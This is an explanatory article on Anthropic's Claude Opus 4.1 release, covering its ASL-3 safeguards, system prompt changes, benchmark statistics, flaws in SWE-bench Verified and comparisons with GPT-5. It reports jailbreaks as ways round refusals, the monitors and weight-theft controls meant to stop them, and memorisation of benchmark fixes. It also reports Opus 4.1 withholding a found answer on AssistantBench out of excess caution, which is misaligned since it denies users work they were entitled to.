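# Claude Opus 4.1, the Anthropic model update released two days before GPT-5

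## What Anthropic released on 5 August 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025. It is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write, reason and produce computer code. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, an American AI company, in 2021. Claude is the name of both its line of models and its chat application. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of Anthropic's main rivals, released GPT-5 two days after Opus 4.1.

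Opus 4.1 updated Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had launched less than three months earlier, on 22 May 2025, together with a cheaper model called Claude Sonnet 4. In the launch post, *Claude 4*, Anthropic called Opus 4 its most powerful model yet. Both models had a mode for near-instant answers and an extended thinking mode, in which they reasoned at length before answering.

Opus 4.1 is a point release, a small update to an existing model marked by a change after the decimal point in its version number. The number alone is weak evidence of how large an update is, because the developer picks it. Anthropic also used a decimal for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, yet called that model its most intelligent so far. But it described Opus 4.1 as "an incremental update to Claude Opus 4" in the 5 August entry of its *Claude Platform release notes*, a running log for developers.

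### The terms of the announcement

Anthropic's short announcement post, *Claude Opus 4.1*, presented the model as an upgrade in agentic tasks (jobs in which a model works through many steps with tools, such as searching the web or running commands), real-world coding, and reasoning. It gave one headline score, 74.5% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Paying users of the Claude application and users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for handing programming work to the model, got access at once. Developers could use the model through Anthropic's API (the interface by which other software calls the model) and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

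Anthropic kept the price at Opus 4's level, $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers pay the input rate for what they send and the output rate for what the model writes back. A request that sends 30,000 tokens of code and gets 2,000 tokens in reply costs 60 cents on either model, 45 cents for the input and 15 cents for the output. If Opus 4.1 wrote 3,000 tokens for the same job, the bill would rise to 67.5 cents. Customers comparing the models' costs therefore have to measure the tokens each uses per finished task.

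Anthropic recommended that customers move from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 "for all uses" and told developers they only needed to change the model name in their code. However, according to the release notes, Opus 4.1 does not accept requests that set both `temperature` and `top_p`, so developers whose software set both had to drop one before switching. Both settings control how varied the model's word choices are. `temperature` adjusts the randomness directly, while `top_p` restricts the choice to the likeliest words.

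Anthropic also said in the post that it planned to release "substantially larger improvements to our models in the coming weeks", without naming a model, a date or a measure of improvement. GPT-5 was widely expected at the time, and the AI news site The Decoder interpreted the release as a sign that Anthropic intended to stay competitive.

### The system card and the safety policy

Alongside the announcement, Anthropic published a system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and their results. The card for Opus 4.1 is a 22-page addendum to an earlier one, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The earlier card runs to more than 120 pages and explains the company's test methods and the reasoning behind its main safety decision. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) repeats that decision in a sentence and refers readers to the earlier card for the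 reasoning.

Anthropic made the decision under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which governs how it tests models for catastrophic risk and matches safeguards to that risk. It first published the policy in September 2023. The version in force when Opus 4.1 was released, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 came out. Version 2.2 describes the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic has measures in place that keep the risk acceptable. No law backed this commitment, and Anthropic (2026) calls the RSP a "voluntary framework". Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2. It released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect that July.

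Under the policy, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards. An AI Safety Level Standard, or ASL Standard, is a package of such safeguards. Its deployment safeguards limit misuse by people with access to the model, and its security safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

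Anthropic said in May 2025 that all its earlier models had run under the ASL-2 Standard. At that level, the company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protects the weights against opportunistic thieves. The ASL-3 Standard is meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. Under it, Anthropic runs separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons information in real time. It also monitors for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals, and pays outsiders who find them. It lists more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. The limit is meant to make copying a very large file take long enough for someone to notice the theft.

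The ASL-3 deployment measures are meant to keep the model from giving people help with weapons of mass destruction, especially extended help throughout a project. Despite its name, ASL-3 is not a general safety grade, and its measures are not aimed at fraud, ordinary hacking or bad advice.

### Why Opus 4 was under ASL-3

Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make, obtain and use weapons. In the May system card, the company reported that Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers. Several outside testing partners found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. This evidence did not prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic said only that it could not clearly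 rule that out. It could rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Sonnet 4 had improved less in the relevant areas and stayed at ASL-2.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as what it called a precautionary and provisional action. The case for doing so was that if the model was below the threshold, the added protections would only use some extra computing power and block some harmless questions, whereas leaving a model above the threshold with only ASL-2 protection might cause irreparable damage. Anthropic also said that acting early let it build and refine the protections before it was certain to need them.

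"Precautionary" makes the step sound more optional than it was. By Anthropic's own summary of the RSP, the company must move to the higher standard when a model reaches a threshold, or when it has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one. Anthropic's testers could not clear Opus 4, so the second condition seems to have been met. Yet the same post describes the move as something the policy *allows*, a case of erring on the side of caution. The difference had little bearing on the safeguards in place that summer, but it affects how much discretion the company had.

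Opus 4.1 inherited this status. Anthropic wrote in the addendum that it deployed the new model under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure", like Opus 4, and referred readers to the May card. Anthropic did not repeat the full process, because it judged the update too small for its policy to require new testing. The question it had left open in May, whether Opus 4 really needed ASL-3, was still open eleven weeks later, so the ASL-3 label does not mean that Opus 4.1 has a proven ability to help build weapons.

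### Working out what changed

Opus 4.1 is a new model, as its separate identifier shows. Developers call Opus 4 as `claude-opus-4-20250514` and Opus 4.1 as `claude-opus-4-1-20250805`. Without this evidence, users who noticed a difference couldn't tell whether it came from a new model or from changes to the instructions, filters and tools around the old one. The final digits of an identifier are a date, but not always the release date, since Opus 4's identifier is dated 14 May and the model came out on 22 May. The old identifier kept working after the update, so developers could send the same request to both models and compare the answers, or keep using Opus 4 despite Anthropic's advice to upgrade.

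It is much harder to establish how Anthropic got from one model to the other, because the company's three descriptions from that day cover results and not method. They also differ slightly on what improved. The announcement lists agentic tasks, coding and reasoning; the addendum lists reasoning quality, instruction-following and overall performance; and the release notes mention only enhanced capabilities and performance improvements.

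The May card outlined how Anthropic trained Opus 4. It listed the sources of the training data, which were public web pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by data-labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. It also named some of the techniques used afterwards to shape the model's behaviour, including human feedback. The addendum has no such section. The closest it comes is a remark that Anthropic built Opus 4.1 to keep most of its behaviour close to that of Opus 4. Anthropic used this remark, which is a statement of design intent rather than a finding, to justify a lighter round of behavioural checks.

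Anthropic could have made this "updated version" in three ways. It could have continued training the finished Opus 4. It could have gone back to the underlying network, before the stages that shape its behaviour, and rerun those stages with better data. Or it could have trained a new network from scratch. The last seems unlikely, because a new network would be an odd way to get a model that behaves like the old one, and because Anthropic gives both models the same reliable knowledge cutoff, January 2025. The published record offers almost no evidence for choosing between the first two. The addendum mentions in passing training environments and "in-training models" that were nearly the same as the released ones, which confirms little beyond the fact that training took place.

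The safety policy has two tests for whether an update needs full reassessment. One depends on how much further training and similar work has accumulated, which outsiders cannot check without an account of the training.

### The system prompt changed too

Most people use Claude through the application, where a second change made the new model's effect harder to isolate. Anthropic had also revised the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists the application's core prompts by date. Opus 4's first prompt dates from 22 May. On 31 July, five days before releasing Opus 4.1, Anthropic replaced it with a version that had twelve more paragraphs. In several of them, Anthropic discourages sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, by instructing the model to point out flaws in dubious theories,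 give honest feedback even when it is unwelcome, and avoid reinforcing beliefs that may be symptoms of mental illness.

The prompt for Opus 4.1, dated 5 August, contains all of this and adds a passage on even-handedness in political and moral argument, which Opus 4's prompt of the same date lacks. A user comparing the two models could therefore also be comparing different prompts, depending on when and where they made the comparison.

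| Comparison | Different model? | Different system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Application: Opus 4 in June, Opus 4.1 in August | Yes | Yes, by more than a dozen paragraphs |
| Application: Opus 4 before and after 31 July | No | Yes, by twelve paragraphs |
| Application: Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, both after 5 August | Yes | Yes, mainly the passage on even-handedness |
| API: both models, with one prompt written by the developer | Yes | No |

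Only the last row isolates the model, because Anthropic's application prompts do not apply to the API. Most casual impressions probably came from the comparison in the first row. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI releases, wrote at the time in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that the two changes would be tricky to disentangle. One user whose reaction he collected praised Opus 4.1 for being more willing to push back than Opus 4. The July prompt instructs the model to do this, and Opus 4 in the application had been getting the same instruction since 31 July. Another user, who had written a system prompt demanding criticism, found the old model cruel and the new one better balanced. That report is somewhat better evidence of a change in the model, since the user's instructions had apparently stayed the same, but it is still one person's impression.

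The published prompts are also incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a public archive he built that shows each revision line by line, including the two that Opus 4 received. He notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or the tool-specific instructions that the application adds. Much of the early enthusiasm for Opus 4.1 came from people using it in Claude Code, where outsiders have no published prompt to compare.

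## How large the improvement over Opus 4 was

Anthropic's headline result for Opus 4.1 was 74.5% on SWE-benchVerified, two percentage points above the 72.5% it had reported for Opus 4 in May. The difference could be a real gain or chance, and even a real gain on a benchmark may not help working programmers much.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each problem is a fault report or feature request that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects are written in the programming language Python. OpenAI, which helped assemble the Verified set in 2024, described the procedure in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model receives the report or request and the project's code from before the developers' change, and has to write its own change. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests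 that the model has not seen, and the model gets credit only if every test passes. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass if the change fixes the fault or adds the feature. Tests in the second set already passed on the old code, and they catch changes that break something else.

Some problems in the original 2023 SWE-bench had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. To remove these, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. A score is the percentage of those 500 that a model solves in one attempt each, so Opus 4.1's two-point gain amounts to ten more problems solved.

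A language model only produces text, so to work on a code project it needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools and runs it step by step through a task. Anthropic used a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files by replacing one piece of text with another. It had given Claude Sonnet 3.7 a third tool, for planning, but dropped it for the Claude 4 models. The scores for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are about as comparable as a developer's own figures can be, because, according to Anthropic's notes on method, both models used this scaffold on all 500 problems, without extended thinking.

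A different scaffold could easily have changed the score more than the new model did. In its May launch post, *Introducing Claude 4*, Anthropic gave a second score for Opus 4, 79.4%. To get it, Anthropic let the model make several attempts at each problem, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and had another model pick the best of the rest. That added 6.9 points, more than three times what the update added, with no change to Opus 4 itself. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page for its own runs of the test, records a significant rise in scores in February 2026, after the research group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. The maintainers of SWE-bench keep a separate ranking in which every model works in the same bare setup, with only a command line.

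### The full set of scores

Anthropic published its comparison of the two models as an image. Willison had Opus 4.1 transcribe the figures and called the improvements "very small incremental gains".

| Test | What the model does | Extended thinking | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | No | 72.5% | 74.5% | +2.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | Completes tasks on a command line | No | 39.2% | 43.3% | +4.1 |
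| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | Yes | 79.6% | 80.9% | +1.3 |
| TAU-bench, retail | Serves simulated customers of a shop | Yes | 81.4% | 82.4% | +1.0 |
| TAU-bench, airline | Serves simulated customers of an airline | Yes | 59.6% | 56.0% | −3.6 |
| MMMLU | Answers questions in many languages | Yes | 88.8% | 89.5% | +0.7 |
| MMMU (validation set) | Answers questions about images | Yes | 76.5% | 77.1% | +0.6 |
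| AIME 2025 | Solves problems from a US high-school mathematics competition | Yes | 75.5% | 78.0% | +2.5 |

The largest gain, 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench, is also the least certain. Anthropic calculated it from a score of 39.2% for Opus 4, but in May the company had reported 43.2% for the same model. Merrill and Shaw (2025) repeated the May figure on the test's own website, in *Anthropic features Terminal-Bench in their latest release and sets a new SOTA*. Measured against that figure, Opus 4.1 improved by 0.1 points. Anthropic does not explain the lower baseline in its notes on method. If the company retested Opus 4 under the same conditions as the new model, perhaps on a revised version of the test, then 4.1 points is the right comparison. But the second score for Opus 4 may also just have been low by chance.

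Anthropic let the models reason for up to 64,000 tokens on the tests that used extended thinking. It had also published Opus 4's scores without extended thinking on four of these tests. On all four, turning extended thinking on raised Opus 4's score by more than the update to Opus 4.1 did. Extended thinking raised the score from 33.9% to 75.5% on AIME and from 87.4% to 88.8% on MMMLU.

Opus 4.1 scored higher on seven of the eight measures. If each measure were equally likely to favour either model, the new one would score higher on seven or more about 3.5% of the time. That figure is rough because the tests measure overlapping skills. But Anthropic had reported the same tests for Opus 4 in May, so it didn't pick them to flatter the update. The consistent direction is better evidence of a real improvement than any single row of the table.

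### The margin of error

Anthropic gave no margins of error for these scores, although it did give them for the refusal rates in the system card addendum. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which an Anthropic researcher had published nine months earlier, explains how to calculate them. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error is the typical size of the difference between a model's score on the sample and its score on the whole pool. When each question is scored as pass or fail, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of questions solved and n is the number of questions.

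The standard error is √(0.725 × 0.275/500), or 2.0 points, for Opus 4 and slightly less for Opus 4.1. If the two scores came from independent samples, you would combine these standard errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a standard error of about 2.8 points for the difference. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it would run from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 7.5.

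This is too pessimistic, because both models attempted the same 500 problems, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, so that only the problems on which they differ add uncertainty.

Anthropic did not publish that breakdown, so the calculation needs an assumed one. Suppose Opus 4.1 solved 30 problems that Opus 4 had failed, and failed 20 that Opus 4 had solved. The difference is +1 on 30 problems, −1 on 20 and 0 on the other 450. Its average is 0.02, the two-point gain, and its variance is 50/500 − 0.02², or 0.0996. The standard error is √(0.0996/500), about 1.4 points, which is half the earlier figure. Other splits with the same net gain of ten give quite different answers:

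| Newly solved | Newly failed | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.9 points | +0.3 to +3.7 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.4 points | −0.8 to +4.8 |
| 60 | 50 | 2.1 points | −2.1 to +6.1 |

The tipping point is at about 26 changed results, 18 gained and 8 lost. With fewer changes than that, the interval excludes zero.

A comparison of single runs would probably show more changes, because the same model often gets different results on the same problem. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran three openly available models through SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds, ten times for each configuration. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Results still varied with the temperature set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Attempts usually diverged within the first few percent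 of the text, and small early differences grew into different approaches to the fix.

The strongest model tested, Devstral-2, solved 76.2% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% in all five. So the same model solved roughly 135 of the 500 problems in some attempts and failed them in others. Opus 4 was a stronger model and may well have been more consistent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not universal, and that evaluators need to measure the spread in their own setup.

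Averaging over repeated runs reduces this kind of noise, and Anthropic probably did some averaging, because 72.5% of 500 problems is 362.5 and 74.5% is 372.5, while a single run can only solve a whole number of problems. In one scaffold, Devstral-2's scores had a standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, of 1.1 points. If the Opus models varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two averages of ten runs about 0.5. With ten runs per model, the two-point gain would almost certainly be real on these 500 problems.

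More runs on the same problems cannot show whether the improvement would carry over to others. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that answering each question repeatedly can remove at most two thirds of the variance in a score. The rest comes from the choice of questions.

Anthropic has not published how many runs it averaged or how often each model solved each problem. Those two facts would mostly settle the matter, though even with them, 500 problems may be too few. Under assumptions he calls reasonable, Miller finds that a test needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The same formula gives about 2,200 for a two-point difference.

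The smaller tests are much less able to detect small differences. Opus 4.1 gained 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. In one of Miller's examples, which uses a test of that size, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

None of this shows that the gain was zero. Two points is still the best single estimate of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified.

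### What customers reported

Anthropic also published reports from three customers alongside the scores. GitHub found Opus 4.1 better than Opus 4 at most things, especially refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) across several files. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, said the model was good at finding the exact correction needed in a large codebase without making unnecessary changes or adding bugs. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, reported an improvement of one standard deviation on its "junior developer" test, about as large as the improvement from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.

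Windsurf's report is hard to interpret, although it sounds the most precise, because Anthropic did not specify what spread the standard deviation measures. The gain could be as small as a point or two if Windsurf meant the spread between repeated runs of one model, or large if it meant the spread between different models. The comparison with Sonnet 4 suggests a larger gain. Mowshowitz argued in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that Anthropic should have led with Windsurf's report instead of its graph of SWE-bench scores.

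Anthropic chose all three reports, which weakens them as evidence. If 20 customers test a new model that is no better than the old one, about three will, by chance, measure an improvement of at least one standard deviation of the noise in their own test. A company that quotes only those three will report their findings accurately but still give readers the wrong impression. Outsiders also can't check the results, because the announcement includes neither the tasks nor the scores behind them.

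Anthropic's launch posts also routinely include praise of this kind. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, for a model released in 2026, contains about two dozen customer statements, all favourable. The three statements about Opus 4.1 may be true, but Anthropic could probably have found three like them for a much weaker update.

### What independent testers found

In the days after the release, Mowshowitz collected mixed reports from people with no stake in the launch. Håvard Ihle, who runs WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems, saw no improvement over Opus 4. On Deep Research Bench, which tests research on the web, Dan Schwartz found the two models equal on average, though Opus 4.1 was better with numbers and data and worse at qualitative reasoning. Schwartz also preferred the new model in Claude Code, but said this could be a placebo effect. One Claude Code user reported a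 higher success rate than with anything they had used before, while another noticed no difference after a day's work.

The independent test closest to Anthropic's own comes from Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) set out to test models under matching conditions, which earlier evaluators had seldom done. They found earlier results for four or more of their models in the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks. Their leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random subset of 50 problems, includes both versions of Opus in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for editing code, and in the Generalist Agent, a multi-purpose one.

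| Scaffold and mode | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, no extended thinking | 50% | 61% (average of 54% and 68%) |
| Generalist Agent, no extended thinking | 34% | 42% |
| Generalist Agent, up to 4,096 tokens of thinking | 30% | 46% |

Opus 4.1 is ahead in each row, and by far more than two points. But with 50 problems, the standard error of each difference is about 10 points if the samples are treated as independent. The two SWE-Agent runs of Opus 4.1 ended 14 points apart with the same setup. The three rows also share the same 50 problems, so they are not independent evidence. They are some evidence that Opus 4.1 was better at coding, but they don't give a good estimate of how much better.

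The scaffold again made more difference than the update. Opus 4.1 scored 19 points higher in SWE-Agent than in the Generalist Agent. Running it in the Generalist Agent without extended thinking cost $478, compared with $382 for Opus 4. Since the price per token was the same, Opus 4.1 must have used more tokens, and some of its lead there may have come from doing more work on each problem.

### What a pass rate can miss

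A practical gain can be larger than a benchmark score suggests. SWE-bench Verified gives a clean three-line fix the same credit as a sprawling one that passes the same tests, so the precision Rakuten described would barely affect the score. Mowshowitz reproduced an unattributed claim that Opus 4.1 finished complex coding tasks up to 50% faster and with 45% fewer tool uses. There is no good evidence for those numbers, and even if they were right, they would not raise the score, because the benchmark doesn't measure speed or tool use.

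A test's instructions can also hide a model's ability. AssistantBench, a test of errands on the web, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 sometimes followed it so strictly that it gave no answer after finding the right information, because it was unsure whether the information was enough.

Mowshowitz concluded that the update probably helped coding agents more than the numbers indicated and changed little elsewhere. That fits the evidence reasonably well, though much of the evidence is impressions from people who knew which model they were using.

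A customer with enough work of their own can get better evidence than any of these sources provide by running both models, with the same prompt and scaffold, on 100 finished tasks whose correct results they know. If the new model solves 15 tasks that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one solved, the gain is ten points with a standard error of 4.4, which is fairly convincing. If the counts are 6 and 4, the gain is two points with a standard error of 3.2, which could easily be chance. It also helps to run each task several times and to record the cost, since a small gain in accuracy may not justify a larger bill.

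### The flaws in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark it had helped to create. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required the solution to be written in one particular way. In one case the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

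The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked to audit because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the unaudited ones. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

These faults could make Opus 4.1's gain look smaller than it was. Opus 4 failed about 138 problems. If those included nearly all of the 82 flawed ones, which seems likely but nobody has shown, Opus 4.1 had only about 56 more sound problems to solve. A net gain of ten would then be almost a fifth of the improvement realistically possible.

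Memorisation could have the opposite effect, because the projects and their fixes are public and a model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, about each problem over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text. Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change, the name of the file and the exact wording of a comment in the code.

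OpenAI did not test whether Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 had memorised fixes. The two models share a knowledge cutoff, so they had probably memorised many of the same ones, which would raise both scores but have little effect on the difference between them. But if Anthropic's undisclosed training between the two versions included more code from these 12 projects, Opus 4.1 may have solved some of the ten extra problems through recall rather than skill.

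According to OpenAI, the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. A model that solved every problem except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the point where further gains depend on passing faulty tests. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score and recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's launch post for Opus 5 led with newer coding tests such as Frontier-Bench and did not mention SWE-bench Verified in its text.

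## How Opus 4.1 compared with GPT-5

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 0.4 points above the 74.5% that Anthropic had published for Opus 4.1 two days earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) called GPT-5 state of the art in coding. On 500 problems, a 0.4-point lead equals two problems. But the companies did not use the same 500 problems, and the difference between the two sets is large enough to reverse the models' ranking.

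### The 23 missing problems

OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems. It left out the other 23 because their known solutions did not reliably pass the tests on its computers, so a correct answer could have failed. Leaving out problems was fairly common. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before fixing the faults and moving to the full 500.

GPT-5 solved about 357 of 477 problems, or 74.9%. Its score on all 500 would depend on how many of the other 23 it solved.

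| Omitted problems solved | Total solved | Score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 71.5% |
| 15, about two thirds | 372 | 74.5%, level with Opus 4.1 |
| 17, GPT-5's rate on the other problems | 374 | 74.9% |
| All 23 | 380 | 76.1% |

GPT-5 would have matched Opus 4.1 with a slightly lower success rate on the omitted problems than on the rest. If the omitted problems were about as hard as the others, which nobody has shown, GPT-5 is therefore a little more likely to be slightly ahead than slightly behind. Epoch AI excludes 16 problems from its own runs for similar reasons, and models had solved 11 of those at least once in another evaluation. Most such problems are therefore solvable on a working setup, but we don't know how many GPT-5 would have solved.

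OpenAI published the names of the 23 problems that GPT-5 did not attempt, so Opus 4.1 could also be scored on only the other 477. Its score on those must be between 73.3% (if it solved all 23 of the omitted problems) and 78.1% (if it solved none). Anthropic could give the exact figure by publishing its results for each problem. Even then, a gap of a few tenths of a point would mean little, because the standard error of one score on this test is about two points.

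### Different prompts and reasoning settings

OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly. It said the same prompt had not helped o3, its earlier reasoning model, so the benefit seems to have been specific to GPT-5. Nobody has published a score for Opus 4.1 with that prompt.

GPT-5 also ran at high reasoning effort, the top of four settings, while Opus 4.1 ran without extended thinking. It's unclear how much this favoured GPT-5. Anthropic had used extended thinking on other tests and may have left it off here because it didn't help. The scores, 74.9% for GPT-5 and 74.5% for Opus 4.1, are best read as what each company could get from its own model.

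Many GPT-5 users weren't using the same model that OpenAI tested. Developers who didn't change the reasoning setting got medium effort. ChatGPT sent some questions to a reasoning model and others to a faster one.

Customer reports didn't show which model was better either. Anthropic had quoted results from the coding company Windsurf in praise of Opus 4.1, but Windsurf told OpenAI that GPT-5 was the best model on its evaluations and made half as many tool-calling errors as other leading models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said whether Windsurf had compared the two models directly.

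### Results from one tester

Epoch AI has since run both models in the same scaffold on the same 484 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page lists a score of 74%, and its Opus 4.1 page lists 73%, a difference of about five problems. Wildeford's launch commentary, *GPT-5*, reported that Epoch AI's run at the time had put GPT-5 below Opus 4.1. The most likely reasons for the reversal are chance and Epoch AI's upgrade of its setup in February 2026.

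GPT-5 had a much clearer lead in mathematics and science.

| Test | Opus 4.1, developer's score | GPT-5, developer's score | Opus 4.1, Epoch AI's listing | GPT-5, Epoch AI's listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% | 74.9% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.9% | 85.7% | 77% | 86% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.0% | 94.6% | – | – |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for AIME) | – | – | 69% | 91% |
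| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | – | – | 2% | 22% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | – | 24.8% | 12% | 25% |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 77.1% | 84.2% | – | – |

Both developers let their models reason at length on these tests, so the conditions were more similar than on SWE-bench Verified. Judging by the developers' figures alone, the gap on GPQA Diamond could be due to chance because the test is so small. The gaps in mathematics are harder to attribute to chance because they are large and appear in both sets of results.

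The two models' customer-service scores are not comparable because they come from different versions of the same benchmark. Anthropic reported 56.0% for Opus 4.1 on the airline part of TAU-bench. OpenAI reported 62.6% for GPT-5 on the airline part of τ²-bench, a later version in which the simulated customer can also take actions.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe a harder coding test they built at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. They wanted longer problems and less risk that models had memorised the answers. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of 500 problems need a change of only one or two lines. The reference solutions in SWE-Bench Pro average 107 lines across about four files.

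The benchmark has a public set of 731 problems from 11 open-source projects. Their licences require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms, which the researchers expected to deter AI companies from training on the code. A commercial set of 276 problems comes from private code that Scale AI obtained from startups. Deng and colleagues also wrote out the requirements for each problem and, where needed, the function names that the tests expect, to keep the tests from rejecting correct solutions, as some in SWE-bench Verified do.

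The researchers ran the models in the SWE-Agent scaffold with the same prompt and a limit of 50 turns, where a turn is one action by the model and its result. They ran Opus 4.1 without extended thinking, as Anthropic had done on SWE-bench Verified.

| Problems | Opus 4.1 | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial set | 17.8% | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| Public set, at most $2 per problem | 22.7% | 25.9% | 23.3% |
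| Public set, without the added requirements and names | 8.2% | 8.4% | – |

Opus 4.1 led on the commercial set by about six problems. A 95% confidence interval for that lead would exclude zero only if the two models got different results on fewer than ten of the 276 problems, which is unlikely for models that each solved fewer than a fifth of them. GPT-5 led on the public set by about 23 problems, and the interval for that lead would exclude zero if the models got different results on fewer than about 140 of the 731. That is quite possible, so the public result is statistically stronger.

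It has a different weakness, because its $2 limit can give a cheaper model far more turns. At every turn, an agent sends the model the whole history of its work so far, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, $2 pays for 11 turns at Opus 4.1's input price of $15 per million tokens and 39 turns at GPT-5's price of $1.25, ignoring output and any discount for repeated text.

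The $2 limit seems to have affected scores a great deal. Without it, GPT-5 rose from 25.9% to 41.8%, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, moving from eight points behind GPT-5 to one point ahead. Deng and colleagues list no score without the limit for Opus 4.1. It had beaten Sonnet 4 on both the commercial set and the capped public set, so it might well have matched or passed GPT-5, though this is a guess.

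Their analysis of failed attempts complicates this explanation. Opus 4.1 submitted a solution in 74% of its failures and GPT-5 in 27%. If the limit had regularly cut Opus 4.1 off, you might expect it to have submitted less often, unless the scaffold automatically submitted unfinished work when the money ran out. In most of its failures, GPT-5 misused its tools and never submitted anything.

I would not lean on these percentages, though.

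Deng and colleagues used GPT-5 itself to sort the failures into types. Their count of 689 failed attempts for Opus 4.1 does not match its score of 22.7% on 731 problems, which implies about 565 failures.

### GDPval

Opus 4.1's best result against GPT-5 came from a test that OpenAI designed and ran. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure how well models do the paid work of 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's response, such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Experts took about seven hours per task on average.

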